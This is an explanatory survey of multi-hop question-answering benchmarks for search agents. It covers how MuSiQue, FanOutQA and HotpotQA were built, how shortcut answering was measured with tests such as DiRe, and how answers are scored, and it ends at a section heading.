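# Multi-hop question-answering benchmarks for search agents: MuSiQue, FanOutQA and FRAMES

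## What a hop is, and when one hop must wait for another

Multi-hop question answering means answering questions that need several facts, usually from several documents. "Where did Billy Giles die?" needs one fact. "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" also needs the currency of that place, which a page about Giles is unlikely to mention. Researchers first gave such questions to reading-comprehension models together with a fixed set of paragraphs. They now also give them to search agents, which are language models that send queries to a search engine, read the results and decide what to do next. Three benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with reference answers) are used for this: MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), FanOutQA, by Zhu, Hwang and colleagues (2024), and FRAMES (September 2024). Some of their questions need a chain of lookups, some need many separate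 lookups and some need both, which determines how an agent has to search.

### Hops and dependency graphs

A hop is one step of a multi-step question, usually one fact that the agent looks up in one source. Trivedi and colleagues treat a multi-hop question as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points connected by arrows that never form a loop. Each point is a hop, and an arrow from hop A to hop B means that B relies critically on the answer to A. This graph is the question's dependency graph.

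The Billy Giles question comes from MuSiQue, which breaks it into three smaller questions: "At what location did Billy Giles die?" (Belfast), "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" (Northern Ireland), and "What is the unit of currency in Northern Ireland?" (the pound sterling). The graph of this breakdown is three points in a row, with one arrow from the place of death to the part of the UK and another from there to the currency. The hops are sequential because an agent that follows the breakdown must identify Northern Ireland before it can look up the currency used there.

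A FanOutQA question with a very different shape asks for the duration, in minutes and seconds, of the top five songs on Billboard's year-end Hot 100 singles list of 2022. One hop fetches the list: "Heat Waves", "As It Was", "Stay", "Easy on Me" and "Shivers". Five more hops fetch the lengths, each from the song's own Wikipedia article, and they range from 2:21 for "Stay" to 3:58 for "Heat Waves". The graph looks like a fan, with an arrow from the list to each song and none between songs. The five lengths are therefore parallel hops. They all have to wait for the list, but the agent can then look them up in any order or all at the same time.

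*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to whole questions. A question has sequential constraints if at least one of its conditions refers to something the agent must identify before it can check that condition. It has parallel constraints if the agent can check each condition independently. The dependency graph is more detailed because it can show both kinds of hop in one question, as it does for the Billboard question.

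### Depth, width and the least amount of searching

Depth and width summarise the shape of a graph. Depth is the number of hops on the longest path through it. Width is the largest number of hops that an agent can look up in the same search round, which is one turn where the agent sends one or more queries and then reads the results. The table adds a third question, "Who is older, Claude Monet or Camille Pissarro?", which *ParallelSearch* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses as its example of two lookups that don't depend on each other.

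| Question | Hops | Depth | Width | Fewest lookups | Fewest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency where Billy Giles died | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Lengths of the top five Billboard songs | 6 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Monet or Pissarro | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. If every hop needs its own page, the minimum number of lookups equals the number of hops. Each query along a path needs a name that only the previous result supplies, so no two hops on the path can share a round, and the minimum number of rounds equals the number of hops on the longest path. An agent reaches that minimum if it sends, in each round, every query for which it already has the names. If it can send only one query per round, the Billboard question takes six rounds instead of two, while the Billy Giles question still takes three.

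Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FORT-Searcher*, prove a formal version of this floor. They imagine an ideal solver that brings no knowledge of its own about the question, never guesses, and uses in its queries only names and values that it has read in the question or in earlier results. For any set of facts that settles the answer, the number of retrieval calls is at least

max(M, d).

Here M is the fewest calls that would collect the evidence if the solver had every name from the start, and d is the length of the unavoidable dependency chain. Deng and colleagues count calls, so five queries sent together count as five. For the Billy Giles question, M and d are both 3. For the Billboard question, M is 6 and d is 2, so the solver needs at least six calls. The depth d does not affect that total and matters only when one counts rounds.

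Real agents often make far more searches than any such minimum, because queries fail and leads turn out to be useless. On the same 150 questions from BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search problems, Sang and colleagues reconstructed each agent's search as a graph with one point per query. The median graph had 103 points for the agent MiroThinker and 6 for an agent running the model Qwen3-32B.

An agent can also need fewer lookups than the graph implies, for example when a single page holds several of the facts. If an article on Giles mentions that he died in "Belfast, Northern Ireland", one lookup covers two hops and the depth falls from three to two. In an example from Deng and colleagues, the question describes a Pacific holding company by its origins in Apia, the capital of Samoa, and its founder's career in hotels. The first search returned a snippet that named the company, Grey Investment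 Group, and mentioned its tourism business. The FanOutQA team tried to prevent such shortcuts by retrieving the 30 Wikipedia articles most similar to each question and dropping the question if any one article contained the answers to all of its sub-questions.

The other reason is that the model may already have a fact in memory. Most current models can recall without searching that Belfast is in Northern Ireland and that people there pay in pounds, so they only need to look up the place of death. In another of Deng and colleagues' cases, the question led through a Roman conqueror and a naval battle to a "legendary queen", and the model proposed Cleopatra before sending any query.

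The number of hops also depends on how finely the annotator split the question. An agent could ask directly what currency people use in Belfast and skip the hop that identifies which part of the UK Belfast is in. Zhu and colleagues chose not to grade agents against their own written breakdowns because a question may have several valid ones. Depth and width describe the annotated graph. They give the true minimum for an agent only when each fact is on its own page, the model can't supply any of the facts from memory, and no coarser breakdown would work.

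### From a single retrieval to a search agent

A language model on its own answers from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a search step: a program finds passages that match the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of RAG, in which the system retrieves once and generates once. That is enough for a question about one fact. But the Billy Giles question contains neither "Belfast" nor "Northern Ireland", so a page on money in Northern Ireland is unlikely to rank high in the results. For the Billboard question, the single search may well find the year-end list, but it will probably miss the article on the song "Heat Waves", because the question doesn't mention that title.

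A search agent repeats the step, and *Agentic-R* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes out its reasoning about what is still missing, then writes a query. The search engine returns passages, which are added to the model's input, and the model reasons again. When it judges that it has enough information, it stops searching and writes the answer. On the Billy Giles question, the agent would first ask where Giles died, read "Belfast", and put that word into its second query. Most set-ups also limit the number of queries. *DetouR* (2026) uses B for the maximum number of follow-up queries the agent may send after its first search.

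Many agents send one query per turn. The agent that Zhao and colleagues trained can write several sub-questions in one search command, with a separator between them. A program splits the command, runs the searches at the same time and returns the results together. In the Monet and Pissarro example, an agent that searches one query at a time needs two searches and three calls to the language model, whereas the parallel agent finishes searching in one round.

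### Adaptive search and its three decisions

Search is adaptive when the next query, or the decision to stop, depends on what the agent has retrieved so far. A single retrieval is not adaptive, since nothing comes after it. An agent that plans everything in advance is harder to classify. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that alternate between reasoning and retrieval from systems that first write a full list of sub-questions and then carry it out. A plan for the Billy Giles question could read "find the place, find its country, find the currency", with a blank in each later step. The agent fills each blank with the previous result, so this meets the definition of adaptive search, but only barely. An agent that drops a plan when a page contradicts it is adapting much more, and three lookups that go as expected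 never require that.

Adaptation involves three separate decisions: what to ask next, how many queries to send at once, and when to stop. Ji and colleagues treat choosing the next step and deciding to stop as different parts of a system's design. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) warns that a label marking the right moment to accept an answer cannot be used to train or test the decision whether to search in the first place, because the two decisions can go wrong in different ways.

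To write its next query, an agent mostly carries forward a name it found in the previous hop. To decide how many queries to send at once, it has to see which hops are independent. Zhao and colleagues reward their agent during training for splitting comparison questions, such as the one about the two painters, and for leaving "bridge" questions whole, because those require it to find an intermediate person or place before it can write the next query. Even when hops are independent, sending more queries does not always help. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) reports that too few queries per round miss needed information and too many bring back repeated or irrelevant passages.

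A search agent can stop too late or too early. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) found both problems when it tested two small agents on three multi-hop datasets, including MuSiQue. An agent with 3 billion parameters kept searching until it used up its budget of eight rounds on 78% to 88% of questions. An agent with 7 billion almost always stopped by itself, but often too soon. On 79% of the MuSiQue questions, a separate checking model could not match every required fact to the evidence the agent had gathered when it stopped. The checker makes mistakes, so some of these may be false alarms, but a follow-up test suggests that many such alarms are real. Roh and Han made the agent continue on 511 questions from HotpotQA, an older two-hop dataset, where it had stopped with facts apparently missing, and the share of correct answers rose from 16% to 32%. Both agents are tiny by the standards of late 2026,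 and the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

The two example questions test these decisions to different degrees. The Billy Giles question mainly tests what to ask next, which the agent has to decide twice, putting first "Belfast" and then "Northern Ireland" into a query. Only one hop is ever ready, so the agent has no choice about how many queries to send. Stopping is easy too, since the last fact in the chain is the answer. In the Billboard question, the agent has to carry names forward only once, from the list to the songs. The main decision after that is whether to send five queries together or one after another, and the length of "Stay" doesn't change what the agent should ask about "Shivers". Stopping takes more care here, because four lengths can look like a complete answer when one is still missing.

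### Scoring the answer

Benchmarks mostly grade the final answer and ignore the search behind it. Two of the common scores come from reading-comprehension tests such as *SQuAD* (2016), and both disregard punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match gives 1 if the answer equals a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 measures how far the words overlap. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

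F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the answer is "President Barack Obama" and the reference is "Barack Obama", two of the answer's three words match, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 1. F1 is then 0.8, while exact match is 0. Counting words can also give a wrong answer the same score as a right one. In the Billy Giles question, the reference is "pound sterling". "British pound" is right and "Egyptian pound" is wrong, but each shares one of its two words with the reference, so both get an F1 of 0.5.

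A model judge avoids this. It is a language model that takes the question, the reference and the answer, and checks whether the answer means the same as the reference. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, had people grade 1,288 answers from eight models, then compared those grades with the scores from three model judges, F1 and exact match. The best judge's correlation with the human grades was 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.40 for F1 and 0.22 for exact match. The weakest judge reached only 0.65, and judges did worse on job titles than on numbers.

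When an answer is a list, a judge can accept or reject each item, and F1 then counts accepted items instead of words. An answer with four of the five correct song lengths and no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. *ListQA* (2026) scores lists this way, and its judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 items.

These scores do not show where an answer came from, so researchers also run the model closed-book, giving it the question without any documents so that it has to answer from memory. If it still answers "pound sterling", the same answer after three searches is weak evidence that the searches were necessary. Researchers cannot tell from the closed-book run whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it, and a British-sounding name makes the pound an easy guess.

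## MuSiQue and questions whose later steps need the earlier answers (2021–2022)

A reader can often answer a multi-hop question without completing every hop. This fault was common in two large earlier datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. MuSiQue was designed to avoid it by joining simple questions into longer ones, and keeping a join only if a model could not answer the later question without the answer to the earlier one.

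### How models skipped hops in HotpotQA

Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) collected the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA* by showing crowd workers the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles and asking for a question that needed both. In about three quarters of cases, the first article linked to the second. This produced bridge questions such as "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", where the reader has to identify Thom Yorke before looking up his birth date. The remaining questions compare two similar things, for example whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams.

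Each question comes with the two paragraphs that the crowd worker saw and eight distractors, which a program picked because their words resemble those of the question. Yang and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and judged that about 6% needed only one of the two paragraphs. Later studies found far more such questions, because they asked whether a reader could reach the answer in one hop given those ten paragraphs.

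For example, one HotpotQA question asks which 1969 satire novel the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known for. The intended first hop identifies the author as Kurt Vonnegut, and the second finds his novel, *Slaughterhouse-Five*. But the question gives the novel's genre and year. If only one of the ten paragraphs mentions a satire novel from 1969, a reader can pick it without learning who wrote *Armageddon in Retrospect*.

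In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) measured how well this shortcut works on HotpotQA, using a model that could not connect two paragraphs. The model used BERT, a language model from 2018, to read each paragraph separately, propose an answer and estimate how likely it was that the paragraph held no answer. It then chose the answer from the paragraph with the lowest estimate. It reached an F1 of 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best multi-hop model in their comparison, although the two scores come from different parts of the dataset.

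People could also skip hops. Min and colleagues gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students, who scored an F1 of 87.4 with all ten paragraphs. A different group without one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82.1. The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand and found that only 27 needed both hops.

In 35 of the others, the distractors were too weak. One question asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat a nature reserve in the Congo was set up to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, the bonobo, and it gives the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Another 26 questions contained redundant conditions. A question about the founder of Kaiser Ventures also describes him as an industrialist and the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight more questions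 needed only one hop under any reading, and the last four had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

A model can do well on even less text. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) trained a model to find the sentence containing the answer while scoring each sentence on its own. It chose correctly for 57% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5% for random choice. One question asks where the hotel company of the Oberoi family has its head office. The reader is supposed to go from the family to the Oberoi Group and then to Delhi, but the sentence that mentions Delhi also contains the words "hotel company" and "head office", so matching words is enough. Chen and Durrett note that finding the right sentence is easier than giving the answer, and that some sentences contain several possible answers, so 57% may overstate what a one-hop model can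 do. They also tested WikiHop, an older dataset where the model chooses from a list of candidates. A model that saw only the question and the candidates, with no documents, was right 60% of the time.

Better distractors made HotpotQA harder for existing models, but they were not enough to prevent shortcuts while the questions stayed the same. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) added documents designed to fool any model that relied on a shortcut, and a leading model's score fell sharply. Min and colleagues replaced the eight distractors with those most likely to mislead their one-paragraph model, which cut its F1 from 67.1 to 46.8. After they trained the same model on questions with such distractors, its F1 rose to 60.1, although it still could not connect two paragraphs.

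2WikiMultihopQA changed how the questions were made. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) generated 192,606 questions from templates and from Wikidata, a database that stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Wikidata records that Summit Entertainment distributed the film *La La Land* and that Bernd Eichinger was a founder of the company. Combining these facts gives the question of who founded the company that distributed the film. For questions of this kind, the program checked that the first article mentions the linking name (here, Summit Entertainment) but not the final answer. This rules out a single page that covers both hops, but a reader can still try to skip the first hop by looking for the one paragraph that names a founder.

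A BERT model that read one paragraph at a time scored 55.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 64.6 on HotpotQA. Ho and colleagues concluded that many 2WikiMultihopQA questions need several hops. But 55.9 is a high score for a model that cannot connect two paragraphs, and it beat the 41.0 scored by an older multi-hop model without BERT that the team also tested. When the team split the dataset, a one-paragraph model solved 154,878 of the questions, about 80%. Ho and colleagues put all of these in the training data and drew the test questions from the rest.

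### The test for disconnected reasoning

A high score for a one-paragraph model proves that shortcuts exist, but not how often a normal model, which reads all the paragraphs together, relies on them. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of this reliance a year before the same researchers released MuSiQue. The paper defines disconnected reasoning as handling separate parts of the evidence independently and then simply combining the results. In connected reasoning, information from one fact affects how the model finds or uses another.

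An example is the question "Which country became independent when the Cold War started?" The supplied text contains two separate facts, that the Cold War started in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. A model using connected reasoning finds the year the Cold War started and uses it to identify the country. A model can also answer "India" without using that year, by looking for any sentence that gives a date for a country's independence, which is disconnected reasoning.

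The test, called DiRe, never gives the model both facts at once. If C is the full set of supplied facts and f₁ and f₂ are the two that the answer needs, the researchers run the model once on C without f₁ and once on C without f₂. The two runs share no information. Each produces an answer and a confidence score, and the test keeps the answer with the higher score. If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it by disconnected reasoning.

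When a question requires more than two facts, the researchers split them into two groups in every possible way and remove one group at a time. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n facts: one for two facts, three for three and seven for four. A correct answer under any split counts as a success for disconnected reasoning.

To apply the test to a model, Trivedi and colleagues compare its F1 on each original question with its F1 on the cut-up version and attribute the lower of the two to disconnected reasoning. XLNet, a strong language model from 2019, scored 71.9 on HotpotQA. After they subtracted the points it could earn without seeing the facts together, only 17.5 remained, roughly as many as for a much simpler model from 2018. On a stricter measure that also required the model to identify the right paragraphs, XLNet scored 14 points higher than the older model. Only 3 of those points came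 from connected reasoning, so most of the apparent progress on HotpotQA had come from better shortcuts.

Researchers can also apply the test to a dataset by training a strong model directly on the cut-up versions, so that it learns whatever shortcuts the questions allow. If its DiRe score is high, the model can answer many of the questions without connecting the facts. The score depends on the model, because a stronger one may find shortcuts that a weaker one misses.

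Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that their test is unfair to models that supply missing facts from memory. This weakness matters more for current language models than it did for those of 2020. For example, a model that has memorized when the Cold War began can connect that year with India's independence even after the researchers remove the sentence about the Cold War. The test then counts the answer as disconnected, although the model did connect the two facts.

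Later models still relied on disconnected reasoning in HotpotQA. In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA*, Ramesh, Sreedhar and Hu (2023) tested models that generate their answers as text. A large model that gave only an answer could reach an F1 of 53.5 on the cut-up questions. Their model, SeqGraph, uses the links between Wikipedia pages and lists the pages it relied on before it answers. It lowered this F1 to 45.7.

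An example from the SeqGraph paper shows that a model can reach the right answer by the wrong path. For the question "What creature of American folklore gained notoriety in 1964?", the annotated path goes from the page on Bigfoot to the page on the Dewey Lake Monster, the correct answer. An earlier model started from a page about Chessie, a sea monster, and still answered "Dewey Lake Monster". SeqGraph listed the right pages in the right order but answered "Bigfoot". The earlier model therefore scores higher on answer exact match and F1.

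### When a shortcut beats doing all the hops

The MuSiQue team used a short calculation to explain why models learn shortcuts. Suppose that a model gets each hop right with probability p, that its errors on different hops are independent, and that it needs every hop to be right. It then answers a question with k hops correctly with probability pᵏ. Suppose also that it can guess the answer to the last hop, without any of the earlier ones, with probability r. Going through all the hops gives more correct answers only if

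r < pᵏ.

A model that is right on 90% of single hops will get all four hops of a question right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If it can guess the final answer 70% of the time without the earlier hops, this shortcut is more accurate, and training that rewards correct answers will favour it. On a two-hop question, the same model would succeed 81% of the time by doing both hops, which is better than guessing. Adding hops therefore makes shortcuts more attractive unless the question writer also makes the last hop harder to guess.

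The calculation is a simplification, because a model may get an intermediate hop wrong and still reach the right answer, and a paragraph that confuses it on one hop may confuse it on the next. The result also depends heavily on how good the model is. At p = 0.99, four hops succeed about 96% of the time, so a shortcut would have to be almost perfect to do better. But a model with more knowledge in memory can also guess the last hop correctly more often, so r may rise with p.

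MuSiQue's design aims to keep r low by checking every connection between hops. In words, the MuSiQue condition is that a model should fail on a hop if one of the earlier answers it needs is hidden. Write qᵢ for the question at hop i, aᵢ for its answer, C for the supplied paragraphs and M for a strong model. For every arrow from hop j to hop i in the dependency graph, the condition requires

M(qᵢ with aⱼ masked; C) ≠ aᵢ.

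In the Billy Giles question, masking "Northern Ireland" leaves a last hop that asks for the unit of currency in a place that the model cannot see. If the model still answers "pound sterling", perhaps because only one of the paragraphs mentions money, the connection fails the test. A hop at the start of the graph has no earlier answer to mask, so it gets a separate requirement: the model must not be able to answer it closed-book, that is,

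M(qᵢ; no documents) ≠ aᵢ.

Otherwise the model could start in the middle of the chain. Both requirements depend on which model is used as M, so a question that passed with a 2021 model may fail with a later one that has stored more facts.

### From single-hop questions to MuSiQue

HotpotQA's workers wrote each multi-hop question as a whole, and researchers looked for shortcuts afterwards. The MuSiQue team combined single-hop questions in an eight-step process, which let them test the connections before anyone wrote the final question.

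MuSiQue builds its multi-hop questions from single-hop questions in five existing datasets based on Wikipedia: SQuAD, Natural Questions, MLQA, T-REx and Zero-Shot RE. It excludes single-hop questions that seemed to have a wrong or ambiguous answer. This mattered more than it would in an ordinary dataset, since one bad question would spoil every longer question built on it.

Next, the team looked for pairs of questions where the answer to the first (the head) is an entity named in the second (the tail). For example, the answer to "What part of the UK is Belfast located in?" is "Northern Ireland", which appears in the question about the currency there. Because different people or places can share a name, the team also checked that the name referred to the same entity in both questions.

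The third step filtered questions using the MuSiQue condition. For each tail question, the team masked the head's answer and gave a trained reading model the masked question, the paragraph containing the tail's answer, and some distractors. They kept the tail only if the model's F1 stayed below a fixed limit, and only 26.5% of tail questions passed. They also tested head questions without any paragraphs and dropped those the model could answer. The Vonnegut question would have failed this filter if the supplied text mentioned only one satire novel from 1969, because the last hop would have been just as easy with the author's name masked.

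The team then combined the surviving pairs into longer questions. If the tail of one pair is the head of another, the two pairs form a chain of three hops. If two heads supply different entities to the same tail, the graph has two separate hops that meet at that tail. Graphs of two to four hops have six shapes.

| Hops | Shape of the graph | What an example question asks for | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
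| 2 | Chain | The successor of the first president of Namibia | 2 |
| 3 | Chain | The currency used where Billy Giles died | 3 |
| 3 | Two separate hops lead to the last | When the company that gave McDonaldization its name first opened in the country where Horndean is | 2 |
| 4 | Chain | When Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who brought Louis XVI style to court died | 4 |
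| 4 | Two separate hops lead to the third, which leads to the last | How many Germans live in the former colony of Prazeres's country on Aruba's continent | 3 |
| 4 | A chain of two and a separate hop lead to the last | When the people who captured Malakoff came to the region where Philipsburg is | 3 |

In the McDonaldization question, one hop finds that the term comes from McDonald's and another finds that Horndean is in England. These hops are parallel because neither depends on the other. The third hop, about the opening date, depends on both, so the question has three hops but a depth of only two. Masking either "McDonald's" or "England" should make the last hop unanswerable.

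In the fifth step, the team divided the questions into training, development and test sets so that no single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph appeared in both the training and test sets. With a random division, a model that had learned during training that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling could have answered a test question with the same last hop without reading any of the paragraphs.

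They then gave each question a context of 20 paragraphs, twice as many as in HotpotQA. One paragraph supports each hop, and the rest are distractors. To find distractors, the team searched with the single-hop questions after masking the intermediate answers. For the currency question, this search tends to return paragraphs about the money of other places, which a model that ignored the first two hops could mistake for the right one. The team drew the distractors from paragraphs that supported other single-hop questions. If the distractors had come from all of Wikipedia, a model might have learned to recognise the kind of paragraph that question writers tend to choose.

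In the seventh step, crowd workers received the single-hop questions and the graph that connected them, and wrote one final question that did not give away the intermediate answers. For example, they turned the three questions about Billy Giles, Belfast and Northern Ireland into "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Some questions are awkwardly worded because the workers had to fit in entities that nobody would normally mention together.

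The last step added a copy of each question with some of the evidence missing from its paragraphs. MuSiQue-Full includes these copies, and MuSiQue-Ans does not.

MuSiQue-Ans has 24,814 questions, divided as follows.

| Set | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14,376 | 4,387 | 1,175 | 19,938 |
| Development | 1,252 | 760 | 405 | 2,417 |
| Test | 1,271 | 763 | 425 | 2,459 |

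Many later studies report their results on the development set, where slightly more than half of the questions have two hops and about a sixth have four. An overall score therefore depends more on two-hop questions than on those with more hops. *CONRAG* (Bänziger, Laguna and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,066 of the set's 2,417 questions as pure chains.

### What people and the models of 2021 scored

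People who answered MuSiQue-Ans questions from the supplied paragraphs had an average F1 of 78.0. The models of 2021 scored far lower, and the best one trailed people by about three times as much as on the earlier datasets. The strongest systems used Longformer, a language model designed for long inputs. Some gave it all 20 paragraphs at once, and others first used a second model to select the relevant ones. The models also did worse on questions with more hops, as the pᵏ calculation predicts for a model that makes mistakes on each hop and has no good shortcut.

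A low score does not prove that a question needs connected reasoning, because unclear wording could also cause it. The team therefore repeated the two tests that had shown models could use shortcuts on HotpotQA. In both tests, the shortcuts worked much less well on MuSiQue. A model that read one paragraph at a time had an F1 score of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. A model trained on the cut-up contexts had a DiRe score of 68.8 on HotpotQA and 37.8 on MuSiQue.

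Shortcuts still work to some extent, however. The model's DiRe score of 37.8 is almost half the human score, even though the model never saw all the evidence together. Part of this may come from the partial credit that F1 gives, and part probably comes from guessing, since a question that asks for a year or a country leaves only a few candidates in 20 paragraphs. A model that gets a particular MuSiQue question right may therefore still have skipped a hop.

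The team also rebuilt the dataset without some of the steps to see which ones mattered. Without the filter on masked questions, the one-paragraph model scored much higher, so joining two single-hop questions at random does not produce a question that needs both. Removing the careful split between training and test sets also made the questions much easier. This shows that a model can skip the early hops if it has already been trained on the last one, regardless of how the question is phrased, which is a concern for any model trained on large parts of the web.

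Reading models improved over the next two years but still scored below people. In 2023, Ramesh and colleagues introduced SeqGraph, which listed the supporting pages and intermediate answers before giving the final answer. Its large version scored 56.9 on the development set. On the test set, they report an F1 five points above the previous best system, which selected paragraphs before answering, and 17 points above the best earlier single-stage system. Compared with an earlier model that also wrote out its reasoning path, SeqGraph gave more exactly correct answers on questions with two or three supporting pages but fewer on questions with four.

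### Unanswerable twins and paired scoring

MuSiQue-Full is based on an idea from the 2020 study of disconnected reasoning. If a model uses each fact independently, removing one fact will not change what it does with the others. In the Cold War example, the model would still find the sentence about India and answer "India", even with the Cold War's start date removed from the text. A model that connects the facts should detect that the text no longer supports an answer. Trivedi and colleagues turned this into a test in which the model has to judge whether the supplied text is sufficient before it gets any credit for its answer. Converting HotpotQA in this way lowered the score that XLNet could reach through disconnected reasoning from 59.8 to 40.7.

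The MuSiQue team made a second, unanswerable version of each question. They replaced the evidence for one hop with other paragraphs, keeping the question and the number of paragraphs the same. In the unanswerable version of the Billy Giles question, the paragraphs might still state that Giles died in Belfast and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling, but none would link Belfast to Northern Ireland.

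The model gets the two versions separately and has to say for each whether the paragraphs are sufficient. The scoring then treats them as a pair:

score = F1 of the answer on the complete version, if both judgements are correct, and 0 otherwise.

A model that answers the complete version correctly but also judges the incomplete version's context sufficient scores 0 for that pair. A model that always gives the same judgement also scores 0, because it is wrong about one version of every pair. A model that guesses at random judges both versions correctly a quarter of the time, and it still has to find the answer.

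Paired scoring is a harder test of reading than scoring the answer alone, but a model's prior knowledge can lower its score. A model that already knows where Belfast is could fill in the missing hop, correctly answer "pound sterling" and lose credit because the text is labeled insufficient. MuSiQue-Full works as intended only if the model relies strictly on the supplied paragraphs, which is an odd restriction for a system whose users mainly care whether the answer is right.

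Judging whether the evidence is sufficient resembles a search agent's decision about when to stop. But in MuSiQue's original task, the model receives 20 paragraphs and cannot search for more. In MuSiQue-Ans, those paragraphs always include everything it needs. Sequential hops are easier in this setting because the model already has the paragraph for the last hop, even if it has not worked out the earlier answers.

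Results on HotpotQA suggest how much supplying the paragraphs helps. Yang and colleagues also tested their model with the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles instead of the ten supplied ones. A program searched these once, using the question as the query, and passed the ten best matches to the model. The model's F1 fell from 59.1 to 30.4 on bridge questions, but only from 55.1 to 50.7 on comparison questions. A comparison question usually names both things to look up, whereas a bridge question leaves one out. Researchers who later gave MuSiQue to search agents also removed its 20 paragraphs, which made the order of the hops matter for retrieval and exposed some questions with more than one defensible answer.

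## FanOutQA and questions about many items at once (February 2024)

A FanOutQA question has about seven hops on average, compared with at most four in MuSiQue, because it asks about several items at once. To answer a fan-out question, the reader has to find a list and then look up something about each item on it, such as the length of each of the top five Billboard songs. Zhu and colleagues point out that people face such questions when they review literature, plan a trip around several sights or compare nearby restaurants.

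FanOutQA justifies a new benchmark by arguing that existing ones miss questions about many items at once. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue stop at four hops, so a model never needs more than a few short paragraphs. Benchmarks for long inputs contain far more text, but some ask only about a single document. Others lengthen the input by adding distractors to questions from the older multi-hop datasets, and Min and colleagues had already found with HotpotQA that extra distractors don't necessarily make a question harder. The text behind a fan-out question is long because the answer comes from many full articles, and a reader who skips one misses part of the answer.

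### How the students wrote the questions

The writers were 379 students in AI or language processing courses at a US university, and they received extra credit. They had one week, ending on 20 November 2023. On the last day, the team saved a copy of English Wikipedia so that later systems could search the same text.

The instructions introduced the idea with three examples. The first, "What was the population of New York and Los Angeles in 1950?", names both cities, so it splits into two lookups. The second asks for the 1950 populations of the five cities that are largest today, which adds a hop because the reader must first find out which cities those are. The third asks where the women in the US president's cabinet were born. The reader has to identify the president, find the women in the cabinet, and then look up seven birthplaces, so this question has a depth of three and a width of seven.

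Students submitted each question with its answer and a decomposition into sub-questions, each with its own answer and a link to one Wikipedia article. They listed the sub-questions that need earlier answers separately from those that don't, so the decomposition also records the dependency graph. Every question had to draw on at least five articles, and no single article could contain the whole answer.

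One of the resulting questions asks which four Ivy League universities have the smallest endowments, and how many Nobel laureates each has. The four names are in the article on the Ivy League, and each university's number is in its own article: 11 for Brown, 3 for Dartmouth, 62 for Cornell and 103 for Columbia. Answering the question takes five hops, with a depth of two and a width of four. Not every question has this shape, and a few are chains.

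The students submitted 1,418 questions, and 1,034 passed the team's checks. A program first flagged any question whose final answer did not consist of answers to its sub-questions, or whose sub-questions cited the same article more than once. The first check probably made it harder for questions that end in a calculation to pass, since a total or an average does not appear among the sub-answers. The team also confirmed that each sub-answer appeared in its cited article.

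The team next checked for articles that the students might have missed. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find the 30 Wikipedia articles whose titles were most similar to the question. If any one of these articles answered all the sub-questions, the team dropped the question. This removes the most obvious shortcut, but the search can miss an article with an unrelated title. The check also allows questions whose answers are all contained in two articles, even though an agent that finds both needs only two lookups.

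Finally, the team used GPT-4 to flag questions that had no objective answer, such as "What are five inventions in the Industrial Revolution?", or that did not specify a unit. They reviewed its suggestions by hand and removed near-duplicates.

### What the dataset contains

The 1,034 questions come with 7,305 sub-questions and draw on 4,121 different articles. Geography and history are the most common topics, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the examples they gave the students. An average question needs seven articles with a combined length of 172,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, and only one of the seven models the team tested had a window large enough for that.

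The team divided the questions into a development set of 310 and a test set of 724. According to Zhu and colleagues' software documentation, each development question comes with its answer, full decomposition, a record of which sub-questions depend on which, and links to the necessary articles. The test questions come with the links but without answers or decompositions. To get a test score, researchers submit their system's answers to the team's public leaderboard, where a program marks them. Because the links are public, anyone can measure evidence coverage on the test set.

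An agent can rarely use what it read for one question to answer another. *PEEK* (2026), which tested whether agents benefit from notes on documents they have already read, found that only 1.1% of pairs of development questions share an article. Grouping questions by topic did not help much, because two questions about geography, for example, usually concern different places.

### Closed-book, open-book and evidence-provided

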